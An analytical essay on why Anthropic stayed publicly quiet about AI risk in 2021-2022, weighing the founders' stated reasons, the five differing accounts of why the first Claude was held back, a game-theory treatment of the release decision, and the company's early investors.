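It would have been hard to tell from the papers' introductions how worried Anthropic was. They give no odds of a disaster and no date by which it might happen. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that AI might have an effect comparable to the industrial revolution, "perhaps in the coming decade", and that the release of untrustworthy systems could be catastrophic. It also said that this belief was the reason the company existed. None of the earlier papers opens with anything so direct. Most of their readers would have been AI researchers looking for methods and results, and technical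 papers seldom contain such statements, so their absence is only weak evidence of deliberate restraint.

### The research that Anthropic did not publish

The papers also give an incomplete picture of what the company was doing. In March 2023 Anthropic said it generally did not publish its capabilities research, which included work such as making large models more efficient, "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It divided the rest of its research into "alignment capabilities", which develops new ways of training models to behave well, and "alignment science", which checks whether those methods succeed.

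Safety research is hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. Training on human feedback was meant to be safety research, but it also made large models more capable and, as Bai and colleagues noted, easier to use and deploy. Anthropic acknowledged that people in AI safety disagreed about whether such work counted as safety research, and maintained that it did. Askell and colleagues admitted that some of their findings could help developers who had no interest in safety. They also published the dimensions of their models, the mix of training data and the computing power used to train each one, so the company was not entirely secretive about how it built its models.

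A policy of withholding capabilities research fits the caution explanation well, because it follows from the worry about speeding up AI. It would also suit a company that wanted to keep valuable methods from its competitors. Anthropic did publish its work on human feedback, which is some evidence against the commercial explanation, since the method plainly helped make a better product. But OpenAI and Google had recently described similar methods of their own, so Anthropic revealed less than it might seem.

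Outsiders had little chance of judging how far Anthropic had got. The largest Anthropic model in the papers on the assistant, red teaming, oversight and Constitutional AI had 52 billion parameters, less than a third as many as GPT-3, although size is only a rough guide to ability. Anthropic said it tried to be careful about demonstrating what its most advanced models could do, even when it published nothing about how they worked. It said it had used the first version of Claude for safety research before offering it to the public.

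## What reasons did the founders give for keeping quiet?

Anthropic's founders gave at least six reasons for keeping quiet, but few of them explain why the company said so little about AI risk in particular. Most came from Dario Amodei. The founders gave some of these reasons in 2021 and 2022 and the rest after March 2023, when the company had already begun to speak publicly about risk.

The founders' later accounts may be less reliable, because people tend to remember their past as more consistent than it was. In July 2025, Amodei told the Big Technology Podcast that "AGI" and "superintelligence" sounded like marketing terms, that he never used them in public, and that he had been consistent about this over the years. But he had used "AGI" several times on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in March 2022. The slip is minor, but it is a reason to trust what the founders said during the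 quiet period over their later explanations of that period.

### What they said at the time

The earliest reason is in the funding announcement of May 2021, where Dario Amodei said the company expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term". Products would come later, and Anthropic offered none to the public for almost two years. This helps explain why it was quiet about itself, since a company with nothing to sell has less use for publicity. It explains less well why Anthropic said little about AI risk, because a research company can publish essays about danger as easily as papers, even without a product.

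Amodei's remark that Anthropic was "relatively low key" came in the last minute of the March 2022 podcast, when Perry, the host, asked where to follow the company's work. Daniela Amodei suggested the website, though she wasn't sure everything was on it. Dario Amodei said that several papers were out and that the company would soon post links to them. He said Anthropic wanted to focus on the research "and not get distracted", and to let the work speak for itself.

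The remark could describe a deliberate policy of caution, but it fits at least as well with a busy company of 35 people that had not got round to updating its website in its first year.

The founders did seek attention for some of their research. In August 2021 Chris Olah talked at length about Anthropic's research agenda in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism. His team later recorded about 15 hours of videos to go with its first paper on reverse-engineering language models, and released some of its software. Daniela Amodei pointed out that a university lecture might reach a hundred students, while anyone could watch the videos at any time.

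Dario Amodei said this work got special treatment because few other groups were doing it, and he thought it would be bad for the field to depend for long on one team. Several organisations were already training models on human preferences, so Anthropic didn't need to encourage anyone to work on that. The founders had therefore thought about when publicity was useful, and they wanted it for a neglected subject that needed more people. Amodei did not extend this reasoning to public warnings, though one could argue for them on the same grounds, since voters and most politicians were neglecting the risk of an AI catastrophe.

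Perry also asked whether Anthropic planned to communicate its ideas about developing AI safely to researchers and policymakers. Daniela Amodei said this was very important to the company and described the work of its small policy team. In this exchange, neither of them discussed communicating with the public, though Amodei had said a few minutes earlier that most people probably didn't know all the ways in which AI was already affecting their lives.

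### Was there any value in talking about catastrophe?

Only one remark from the quiet period looks like a direct reason for saying little about catastrophe. Dario Amodei told Perry he was not sure how much value there was in "talking about that a lot today". Out of context, the remark sounds like a decision not to warn people.

In context, Amodei's remark about "talking" is more likely to be about research methods. He was explaining how Anthropic differed from other organisations with the same worry, some of which developed theories about how an AI might escape human control. He thought this work could become unproductive unless researchers tied it to problems they could observe in existing models. He probably used "talking" to mean theorising among specialists. He may have felt the same way about newspaper articles, but he didn't say so.

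The word "today" also limited Amodei's doubt to the value of such talk at that stage, which left room for him to change his mind as the evidence grew. Anthropic's papers, which focus on measurable faults in existing models, fit this reading.

Perry asked the Amodeis what sort of future they hoped for. Dario Amodei replied that blind pessimism and blind optimism were the two least useful attitudes. He thought they could create fear, complacency or both at once. He preferred to pick a problem he could help with and try to make things go a little better. He said that the most Anthropic could do might be to raise the chance of a good outcome by a very small amount.

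This is a reason to avoid only warnings that treat disaster as certain. Someone who accepts it could still say calmly that AI might cause a catastrophe and that nobody knows how likely this is. Amodei had said roughly that to Perry earlier in the conversation.

Amodei still disliked doom-saying after he began to speak more openly about AI risk. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, set out to map the risks of powerful AI and begin a plan to defeat them. Semafor reported that the essay ran to 19,000 words and warned against both "doomerism" and dismissiveness. It discussed AI systems seizing power, autocratic states using them for repression, and individuals making biological weapons. Since his dislike of doom-saying didn't stop him from writing about these risks in 2026, it can't have required him to stay silent in 2022.

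But it may have affected the tone. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that Amodei had stated his views but thought he was unfair to people who worry more. Mowshowitz summarized Amodei's essay as admitting that AI might kill everyone while cautioning readers not to take this too seriously or say it too plainly. Someone with that instinct might well have put off writing about the subject, though this is a guess about temperament.

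### "Show, don't tell"

The company itself first explained why it had said little in March 2023, when it began to speak more openly. *Core views on AI safety* gave Anthropic's motto as "show, don't tell" and said the company had concentrated on a steady stream of safety research. It said the time now seemed right to state its views because more people had become aware of progress in AI.

This explanation came late, but Dario Amodei had said much the same a year earlier when he talked about letting the research speak for itself. Anyone can check that the company published the papers.

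The motto works much better for research methods than for forecasts. An experiment can show other researchers that a way of training an assistant works, but no experiment in 2022 could show an ordinary reader that AI might cause a catastrophe, because no AI system was capable of causing one. A company that strictly followed the motto would have to stay silent about any danger that had not yet appeared. Anthropic also described the research as having value for "the AI community", so its main audience was not the general public.

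The same statement suggests some embarrassment. Anthropic conceded that its view of AI might sound "implausible or grandiose", and that almost everyone who had made such claims about their own work had been wrong, "often laughably so". It didn't say this was a reason it had waited, but the founders often discussed credibility in their later accounts.

### Dario Amodei's own profile

In the August 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Patel asked Amodei why he was less public than other chief executives and did not post on Twitter. Amodei said he was proud of this and wanted people to think of him as boring. He said he had seen colleagues tie their incentives to a crowd's approval, which he thought could "destroy your mind" and in some cases your soul.

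His example was people who had become known on Twitter as sceptics of deep learning (the use of large neural networks). He thought some of them had since changed their minds but couldn't say so without giving up the persona that had made them popular. He wanted to protect his ability to think differently from other people.

Amodei also disliked treating companies as personalities, and mentioned the "cage match" between chief executives. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had talked that summer about fighting each other. Amodei wanted people to judge Anthropic as a "nameless, bureaucratic institution" with its own incentives, because a friendly face could mislead them.

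Like sceptics, people famous for predicting a catastrophe would find it hard to announce that the evidence had changed. This is a respectable reason for caution, and it fits the part of the caution explanation about judgement.

If Amodei wanted people to look at the institution, he had a reason to stay out of the newspapers himself. That doesn't explain why the company published no statement of its beliefs, or why none of the other founders wrote one. It would even have been a reason for the company to state its beliefs publicly, as it eventually did in March 2023.

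Amodei was already fairly visible in public when he gave Patel this explanation. Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reports that he spoke at a conference in July 2023, and he testified before the Senate the same month. Also that month, Willison (2023) quoted the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose, who had visited Anthropic and found that "dread was a dominant theme". Roose compared the experience to reviewing a trendy restaurant where the kitchen staff wanted to talk only about food poisoning. Amodei therefore still held the preference he described to Patel while he and his company were becoming much more public.

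### The fear of crying wolf

The founders' most direct argument against sounding an alarm dates from May 2024. Perrigo reported that Amodei said that if making AI safe proved nearly impossible, he would want Anthropic to gather "very strong evidence" and then tell government officials that there was a clear and present danger. Amodei said he couldn't do that yet because "I don't think it would be credible."

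Amodei was talking about the most serious warning he could give, and he evidently did not hold milder warnings to the same standard. Ten months earlier, he had told senators that AI systems able to "create large-scale destruction" might exist as soon as 2025. Even if he already held that standard in 2021, it would have kept him from declaring an emergency but not from explaining why he was worried.

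His co-founders made a broader case in *Building Anthropic*, a conversation Anthropic recorded around the end of 2024. The transcript does not identify the speakers. One of them said that if a building's fire alarm goes off every week, nobody will care when there is a real fire. Another said the company had to avoid "crying wolf" by declaring that innovation must stop. A third recalled learning early on to make fewer promises and keep more of them, because "trust and credibility are more important than any particular policy".

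Most of this was about Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, a later set of rules that ties stricter safety measures to tests of what a model can do. The founders were explaining when the company should halt its own work, and only the remark about promises refers to its early days. The comparison with a fire alarm also fits the quiet years badly. It concerns the danger of repeated false alarms, and Anthropic had not yet raised one, so a single essay in 2021 would hardly have made the public stop listening.

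A harder problem is that the strong evidence needed to make an alarm credible might arrive too late for the alarm to help, if Anthropic's view of the worst case is right. In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic wrote that signs of the worst case might be "sudden and hard to spot", and that this case might look like a good one until very powerful systems existed. It concluded that it should act as though the worst case were possible unless it had enough evidence to rule it out. An early warning that admitted its uncertainty would have been one way to avoid this problem.

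In *Building Anthropic*, the founders also remembered AI researchers in the mid-2010s as still scarred by the "AI winter", a period when earlier promises had failed and interest had collapsed. Ambitious claims seemed unscientific, which made it hard to talk about safety, because people had to believe that AI could become powerful before they would worry about it. One founder thought the field took until about 2022 to get over this. Another compared it to 1939, when the physicist Enrico Fermi resisted the idea of an atomic bomb because it seemed crazy, while Leo Szilard took it seriously because he was worried.

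*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and Olah worked on at Google, was partly a response to that climate. One founder called it almost a political project. He had talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for it, and the aim was to list problems that credible people at several institutions would accept as reasonable. He no longer thought they were quite the right problems, but he still valued the paper as a way to build consensus.

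Anthropic's early papers take a similar approach, making modest technical claims that a sceptical colleague could accept. The founders may have kept the habit from a time when they needed it. They did not draw this connection themselves, and one of them criticised that kind of respectability, saying that what passes for common sense in the field is often "herding behavior masquerading as maturity and sophistication".

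### Speaking louder as the systems improved

In 2025, by contrast, Amodei told the Big Technology Podcast that he had wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly" as powerful AI came closer, and that Anthropic had a duty to warn the world. He said he spoke up more when he worried that work on the risks was falling behind the technology. He put the chance that models would stop improving within two years at 20 or 25 per cent, and said he would be fine with people making fun of his warnings if that happened.

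This suggests that the founders said little early on because the danger seemed further away, which fits his remark in 2022 about the value of talking "today". But the founders didn't think the danger was remote. They wrote in March 2023 that many of them had considered very rapid progress quite likely since they discovered the scaling laws, which they dated to 2019. Amodei's readiness to look foolish in 2025 is also hard to reconcile with the fear of crying wolf, unless he had become much more confident in his view.

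In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei added that policymakers had been hard to persuade while AI still looked like a mundane technology, comparable to a new consumer app or cryptocurrency. He also thought good rules had been hard to design before anyone knew what form the risks would take. He was describing the years since AI became a major commercial technology, most of which came after the quiet period. Persuasion must have been harder still in 2021, before he could point to ChatGPT. But he kept issuing warnings throughout the years he described, so he can't have thought a doubtful audience was reason enough to say nothing.

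Set beside what Anthropic did, the stated reasons vary a good deal in how much support they have.

| Reason | When the founders gave it | What it explains | Support from conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research comes first | May 2021 | Quiet about the company | Strong: no public product until 2023 |
| Let the research speak | March 2022, March 2023 | Quiet about the company, and partly about danger | Strong for researchers as an audience, weak for the public |
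| Little value in talking about existential risk | March 2022 | Possibly quiet about danger | Some: papers mostly on existing faults |
| Avoid hype about giant models | March 2022 | Quiet about capabilities | Strong: Claude kept private, capabilities research unpublished |
| Avoid doom-saying and blind optimism | March 2022 | The tone of warnings | Some: he kept to it when he later spoke out |
| Avoid a crowd's approval | August 2023 | Amodei's own low profile | Mostly his word |
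| An alarm needs strong evidence | 2024 | Quiet about the gravest danger | The founders' word, as far as 2021 and 2022 are concerned |

### Can a warning work as hype?

The aversion to hype is the best supported of these reasons. When Perry asked about race dynamics in March 2022, Amodei said that Anthropic shouldn't "ramp up excitement or hype about giant models" and that it should encourage other developers to set a good example too. The company acted on this within months by keeping Claude private. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he still attributed that decision to fear of an arms race. But the aversion to hype can explain why Anthropic said little about danger only if warnings also create excitement.

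Anyone who warns that AI might cause a catastrophe is also saying that AI will be extremely powerful, and can't choose which part the audience acts on. An investor may hear mainly the second part and put money into AI, and a government may decide that it has to build powerful AI before its rivals do.

Anthropic's recent history shows how statements about a model's dangers can also advertise it. In 2026 the company held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview because of what it could do in a cyberattack. Daniela Amodei said in her Stanford talk, which McDowell published, that this decision had put the company "in the news a lot lately", and that its customers would all love to use the model. Dario Amodei, arguing for regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, cited the same model as proof that AI systems had become "tools of global and national strategic consequence".

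The forecasts behind the warnings can also promote the company. On the Big Technology Podcast, Amodei said he felt urgency because AI was improving exponentially. In the same answer, he said Anthropic's revenue had grown from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024, and to well over $4 billion by the middle of 2025. In January 2026, Quartz described Amodei's long essay as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital".

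The founders had seen something like this before they started Anthropic. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse it. Withholding a model on safety grounds shows people that its developer thinks it is powerful enough to be dangerous. In *Building Anthropic*, one founder recalled sitting in an English airport, using the model to write fake news articles, and messaging Dario Amodei that it might have huge policy implications. He called the work on GPT-2's release "kind of wild".

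The founders could reasonably have feared that warnings would speed up the race, but none of them gave that reason in the statements from 2021 and 2022. Amodei spoke then only of hype about models and advances, so applying what he said to warnings is an inference.

The argument is also much stronger for some warnings than others. If Anthropic had announced in 2022 that its unreleased chatbot frightened its own staff, rivals would have learned something valuable. They would have learned very little from an essay on why advanced AI might be dangerous, because organisations in several countries had already built models as large as GPT-3 and knew about the scaling laws. ChatGPT, a product people could try for themselves, set off the rush of investment at the end of 2022.

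Anthropic's researchers had already discussed risk without advertising their best model, by taking their main examples of sudden jumps in ability from GPT-3 and Gopher. The founders could have done the same when writing for the general public.

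## Why was the first version of Claude not released in 2022?

Anthropic probably kept the first Claude private because its leaders feared starting a race and did not yet trust the model. The decision is the best evidence that their caution was sincere, since they passed up a chance at fame and money. But every known account of their reasons dates from after ChatGPT showed how much a chatbot could be worth, and the accounts do not quite match.

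### Five accounts of one decision

The earliest account seems to be in Anthropic's March 2023 statement of beliefs. The company said it had trained Claude in the spring of 2022 and had prioritized safety research with the model over a public release. It had since begun to deploy Claude, now that the gap between the model and the best public ones was smaller. The explanation appears in a passage on capabilities research, just after Anthropic says it doesn't want to speed up AI progress. It does not mention misuse or any commercial cost.

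Four months later, Roose (2023) gave a different reason in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*. He wrote that the company had built a version of Claude months before ChatGPT but never released it, because employees feared how people might misuse it. Roose had spent several weeks at Anthropic for the New York Times while the company prepared to launch Claude 2. He gave the decision a single sentence and named no source for it, so misuse may have been the main reason or just the one that came up.

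According to Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022, and the team was in awe of it. Perrigo writes that Dario Amodei knew releasing it could make the company rich and famous, but worried about the consequences. He chose to keep testing it internally to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Amodei told Perrigo he suspected this was the right decision, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

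Amodei gave a fuller explanation in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. The host, Mike Froman, said a cynic would call the company's sense of mission marketing, and asked for examples of how it had affected Anthropic's products and strategy. As one example, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the first Claude by roughly six months because the technology was so new that the company wasn't sure of its safety properties, and because it wasn't sure it wanted to be the one to start a race. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences" but had set the culture of the company.

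By February 2026, Amodei was explaining the decision mainly as a way to avoid an arms race. He said on a podcast hosted by Nikhil Kamath that Anthropic had feared a release would start one and leave too little time to build such systems safely, the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported. Anthropic felt free to release its own model once another company had gone first. Amodei thought the world had probably "gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

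| Account | When Claude was ready | Why Anthropic held it back | Cost to Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, March 2023 | Spring 2022 | Safety research came first, and the gap to public models was larger | None mentioned |
| Roose, July 2023 | Months before ChatGPT | Employees feared misuse | None mentioned |
| Perrigo, 2024 | Summer 2022 | Fear of a race, and more safety testing | Probably billions of dollars |
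| Council on Foreign Relations, March 2025 | About six months before its release | Uncertain safety, and reluctance to start a race | "Real commercial consequences" |
| NDTV, February 2026 | 2022, before ChatGPT | Fear of an arms race that would leave too little time for safety | Probably the lead in consumer AI |

The sale of shares in the autumn of 2026 gave Anthropic an obvious occasion to explain the decision again. The cover pages of its prospectus described its public purpose and its unusual voting structure but did not mention the decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company wanted to sound as normal as possible to investors, and that the filing played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Singh begins his article on the company by noting that the founders have told investors they would make one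 decision all over again. He presumably means the decision to hold Claude back, though he does not name it there.

The accounts also differ about who was afraid. Roose attributed the fear to employees, while Perrigo described Amodei struggling with a difficult choice. Singh described a discussion on the company's Slack in which some staff worried most that, if Claude succeeded, other laboratories would rush out their own chatbots and might spend little time testing them. Amodei shared enough of this fear to hold Claude back. In a company of about 50 people, these accounts could easily all be true.

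### How long did Anthropic wait?

Perrigo puts the decision about three months before ChatGPT's release, which means late August or early September 2022. Anthropic formally introduced Claude a little over six months later, in March 2023, which is consistent with what Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations. If the wait began in the spring of 2022, as the company's account implies, it lasted nine months to a year.

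The most likely explanation is that developers train a chatbot in stages, first on text and then on human feedback. Anthropic may have been giving the date of the first stage, and Perrigo the date of the last. A similar ambiguity might explain why Roose wrote that Anthropic "never released" the early version, while Amodei spoke of a delay. If the company kept improving Claude over the winter, the model customers received in March 2023 was different from the one staff had argued about in the summer.

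The fear of starting a race can explain only about half of the six months. Until 30 November 2022, Anthropic's leaders could believe they were preventing one. After that, as Singh points out, keeping Claude private could do little to slow OpenAI. In Amodei's 2026 account, the release follows directly from the start of the race, but more than three months passed between them.

Anthropic spent at least part of that time on limited testing. By March 2023, a handful of partners had been using Claude for months, including the search engine DuckDuckGo, the workplace software company Notion and the question-and-answer site Quora. This testing could have been a safety measure, ordinary product development or both. A company that had never sold anything would have needed servers, an interface and a way to deal with customers, whatever it thought about race dynamics. When Roose visited in 2023, the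 staff preparing to launch Claude 2 still worried that too many new users might overwhelm the servers.

Anthropic might therefore have struggled to launch a popular chatbot in September 2022 even if it had wanted to. None of the five accounts mentions this possibility. If so, Anthropic gave up less than the later accounts suggest, though its fear of a race could still have been sincere.

### Which reasons fit together?

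A company can fear misuse, unsafe behaviour and a race all at once, and Amodei linked two of these fears in 2026 when he said an arms race would leave too little time for safety. But they imply different conditions for release. A company worried only about its model's behaviour would release it when the tests came out well, whatever its rivals were doing. If it was worried about starting a race, it could release the model as soon as somebody else had started one.

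In March 2023, Anthropic said it was releasing Claude because public models had nearly caught up, and it did not mention any test that Claude had passed. This suggests that the race was part of the company's thinking from the earliest account, although the word does not appear in that passage. Elsewhere in the same statement, Anthropic warned that rapid progress might trigger "competitive races" in which companies or nations deployed untrustworthy systems. Amodei had also spoken against hype about giant models in March 2022, before the decision not to release Claude, so he can't have invented the worry after losing the lead to OpenAI.

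The same condition fits a fear of misuse, because once anyone can ask ChatGPT to write a fraudulent email, a second chatbot of similar ability adds little to what a criminal can do. The condition fits less well with the idea that Anthropic simply waited until it knew Claude was safe.

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody truly knows what a model is capable of until a million people are using it. Internal testing could have gone on for years without settling that question. He had made a related argument to Roose, that a company which never ships anything might solve all the safety problems while the public goes on using less safe models. Both are reasons to release a model eventually, but not to release it at any particular time.

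Claude 2 provides better evidence that safety mattered for its own sake. Roose reported that Anthropic took months to release the model, partly because the company's red-teamers kept finding new ways it could become dangerous. By then the race was well under way, so Anthropic could not have prevented it by waiting, and the company had a strong commercial reason to hurry. This delay in 2023 makes it easier to believe that Anthropic also delayed the earlier model over safety in 2022.

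The emphasis on the race grew over time. One unflattering explanation is that giving up a fortune to protect the world makes a better story than holding back a chatbot because it might behave badly. Amodei told the story in 2025 when asked whether the mission was marketing. Perrigo found that many people in AI safety thought Amodei more credible than other chief executives who gave similar warnings, because they saw the decision not to release Claude as a sign that Anthropic put safety before money and acclaim. Anthropic has benefited from this story, which is a reason to look for evidence from before the company could benefit from telling it.

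### Did anyone mention it in 2022?

No known public statement from 2022 mentions the decision. Jack Clark could have mentioned it when he testified to the Senate that September, weeks after the events Perrigo describes. An Anthropic model wrote his conclusion, but he did not present it as the kind of system the company was keeping from the public.

Amodei said on Kamath's podcast that the decision was public and "well documented". The decision is public now, but the documents are accounts the company and journalists produced afterwards. If the Slack discussion took place as Singh describes, the messages would be much better evidence, because the people who wrote them did not know ChatGPT was coming.

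The lack of any announcement does little to settle why Anthropic waited. One would expect Anthropic to stay quiet if it was trying to avoid a race, since rivals would have learned from an announcement that an impressive chatbot was possible. One would also expect it to stay quiet if its product wasn't ready.

### What did the decision cost?

Perrigo wrote that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but he did not show how he reached that estimate. Amodei's estimate that Anthropic gave up the lead in consumer AI is equally hard to check. Both assume that Claude would have matched ChatGPT's success, which it might not have. OpenAI was already well known and had been selling access to its models since 2020, while Anthropic had no product and few people had heard of it.

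The size of the loss also became clear only later. Amodei may well have expected a release to bring fame and fortune, as Perrigo wrote, but in the summer of 2022 he could not have known that a chatbot would set off a rush of investment across the technology industry. His decision should count as a sacrifice of what he thought he was giving up at the time, which was probably much less than billions of dollars. In return, the company gained a reputation for restraint, though only after people learned of the decision.

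### The prisoner's dilemma

Amodei compared his decision to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners must each decide whether to betray the other or stay silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Amodei saw the same problem in the AI industry, where the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes those that act responsibly.

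Suppose that two companies have each built a powerful chatbot. The payoffs below are invented, and a higher number is better for the company.

| | Company B holds back | Company B releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Company A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **Company A releases** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by releasing and 3 by holding back. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and nothing by holding back. A therefore does better by releasing in either case, and so does B. Both release and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

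These payoffs include only what each company gains for itself. Suppose A also cares about the harm a race would do, *r*, and subtracts it from its payoff whenever either company releases. If B holds back, A compares 3 with 5 − *r*, so it should hold back as long as *r* is greater than 2. But if B will release at the same time whatever A does, A compares −*r* with 1 − *r*. Releasing is then better by 1 however harmful the race is, because A can't prevent it. Caring about a race changes what A should do only if A can affect whether or when the race happens.

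Even if B will release in *m* months whatever A does, A can delay the race until then by holding back. If A values each month without a race at *v*, holding back is now worth *mv* − *r* and releasing is still worth 1 − *r*, so A should hold back if *mv* is greater than 1. If B will release in three months, each month has to be worth more than a third of a point. If B will release next week, *m* is almost zero, and A would give up its lead for almost no delay.

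In 2022 the wait turned out to be about three months, which Amodei could not have known in advance. He later estimated that the world gained a few months, which is reasonable if releasing Claude in September would have started the same race that ChatGPT did. If a chatbot from a little-known company would have gone mostly unnoticed, the race would have started in November anyway, and the world gained nothing from Anthropic's restraint.

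Companies other than OpenAI might also have released a model first. Amodei said on the podcast that "a couple of other companies" could see how powerful the models were. One release is enough to start a race, so the chance of avoiding one falls as the number of capable companies grows. If three rivals each had an 80 per cent chance of holding back for another year, independently of one another, the chance that all three did would be only about 51 per cent. Amodei called the episode a "one-time overhang", apparently meaning that a few companies had privately built up abilities the public did not yet know about, which could not happen again once ChatGPT was out.

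Anthropic could use the extra months for safety research on Claude, but voters and most officials could not use them to prepare, because they didn't know that such a chatbot existed or that its makers were worried about it. Perrigo pointed out that ChatGPT alerted regulators to a danger that Amodei had worried about for years. By delaying a race, Anthropic may also have delayed the public's awareness of the risk, and it did nothing else at the time to make up for that.

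### Restraint that nobody could see

Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes escape the prisoner's dilemma. Each can hold off on a release as long as the other does, because both know that a release would end the arrangement. But this works only if each company can tell what the other is doing.

Because Anthropic kept its restraint secret, it gave OpenAI no public reason to hurry or to wait. OpenAI's managers could not have known from Anthropic's public statements whether their former colleagues had a chatbot ready, or whether they planned to launch it the following week or keep it private for a year. Even managers willing to wait as long as Anthropic did could not have known that Anthropic was waiting.

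If Anthropic had announced that it was holding Claude back, OpenAI would have learned that Anthropic was willing to wait, but also that it had a chatbot worth competing with.

A company can get around this problem by publishing a rule in advance, which tells rivals how it will behave without revealing what it has built. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards, and it did so in its responsible scaling policy. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies followed suit within a few months, which they could not have done if the decision had been private. He told Perrigo that he wanted to change the industry so that there was no prisoner's dilemma and everyone had an incentive to do the right thing.

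Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank that studies AI, told Perrigo that such public commitments were voluntary and could easily give way to the profit motive. But a rival can at least see when a company breaks a published rule. If Anthropic had changed its mind in October 2022 and released Claude, nobody outside the company could have accused it of breaking a promise.

### Did word of Claude reach OpenAI?

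Holding Claude back would have done less good if OpenAI found out about the model anyway. In an online forum discussion of Anthropic's March 2023 statement, one commenter suggested that news of what Claude could do had leaked to OpenAI employees. The commenter's best guess was that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude and been impressed. They gave this a probability of only about 30 per cent, since there were many other possible explanations.

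A leak is plausible because Anthropic's founders and several of its early staff had come from OpenAI, and people in the two companies knew one another. Singh writes that in November 2022 hardly anyone "outside the business" had heard of Anthropic's chatbot, which leaves open the possibility that people inside it had. But the commenter named no witness and produced no document, and even if a rumour about Claude reached OpenAI, the company may not have acted on it.

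OpenAI did not need a leak to build ChatGPT, because it had its own models, years of experience selling access to them, and a similar method of training them on human feedback. Anthropic's work on an assistant was already public, because its researchers had published a long paper about one in April 2022. At most, OpenAI could have learned from a rumour how good the newest version was, and perhaps come to fear that Anthropic was about to release it.

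Keeping the decision secret would have caused that fear. People who heard about an impressive demonstration would have learned that Anthropic had a strong chatbot, but perhaps not that Amodei intended to keep it private. Such a rumour could provoke a rival as much as an announcement would, without reassuring it.

Another commenter replied that Anthropic might have shown restraint by not competing to launch first, even if it had added to the pressure on OpenAI. This commenter ranked the choices by how much they would speed up AI development, from least to most: building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors hear about, showing it off in public demonstrations, and releasing it to customers with a lot of publicity. On this ranking, a leak moves Anthropic from the second choice to the third, which would still speed up development much less than what OpenAI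 did. A third participant objected that a choice isn't good just because others are worse.

The evidence for restraint is much stronger than the evidence for a leak. Roose and Perrigo, who both visited Anthropic, reported that it had a working chatbot before ChatGPT, and nobody disputes that OpenAI released its product first. This shows what Anthropic did, but not whether its restraint slowed anyone down.

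A leak would also count against Anthropic's decision to build Claude, rather than the decision not to release it, which is the one Amodei defends. Suppose that OpenAI would have released ChatGPT at the end of February 2023 if Claude had never existed, and that rumours about Claude brought the date forward by three months. Keeping Claude private would still have delayed the race by about three months compared with releasing it in early September 2022. But building Claude would have brought the race forward by three months compared with building nothing.

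## Did the need to raise money explain the quiet?

Anthropic needed a lot of money to train Claude and had no customers to supply it. Before ChatGPT came out, the company raised $704 million in two rounds, mostly from people who already feared an AI catastrophe, so it had little reason to hide its own fears from them. It also had a reason to assure them that it wouldn't start a race, and Dario Amodei reportedly gave several people such assurances in private.

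### Who paid for the first two years

In early 2021 Amodei approached several potential investors, including Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped found Skype and had funded AI safety projects for years. Tallinn led the first round, of $124 million, which Anthropic announced that May. The other investors it named were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; James McClave; and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes Tallinn and Moskovitz as well-known investors in effective altruist circles. Tallinn has remained concerned about AI since investing, and Dina's *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (2026) quotes him as wanting the training of AI models to stop.

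Anthropic announced its second round, of $580 million, in April 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm Alameda Research, and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, also took part. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again.

Most of this second sum came from FTX. According to *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026), Bankman-Fried paid $500 million for 13.5 per cent of the company in late 2021, which implies a valuation of about $3.7 billion. Huxiu reports that he bought the stake in October 2021 through Alameda. His $500 million was 86 per cent of the second round and 71 per cent of everything Anthropic had raised by then. He was also illegally using his customers' money for other investments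 at the time, and he is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud.

| Investor | First round | Second round | Worry about AI catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jaan Tallinn | Led | Joined | Had funded AI safety for years |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Joined | Not named | Prominent in effective altruism |
| Center for Emerging Risk Research | Joined | Joined | Concerned with dangers from new technology |
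| Sam Bankman-Fried | Not named | Led | Shared Amodei's concerns about powerful AI |
| Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh | Not named | Joined | Effective altruists at Bankman-Fried's companies |
| James McClave | Joined | Joined | Unclear |
| Eric Schmidt | Joined | Not named | Unclear |

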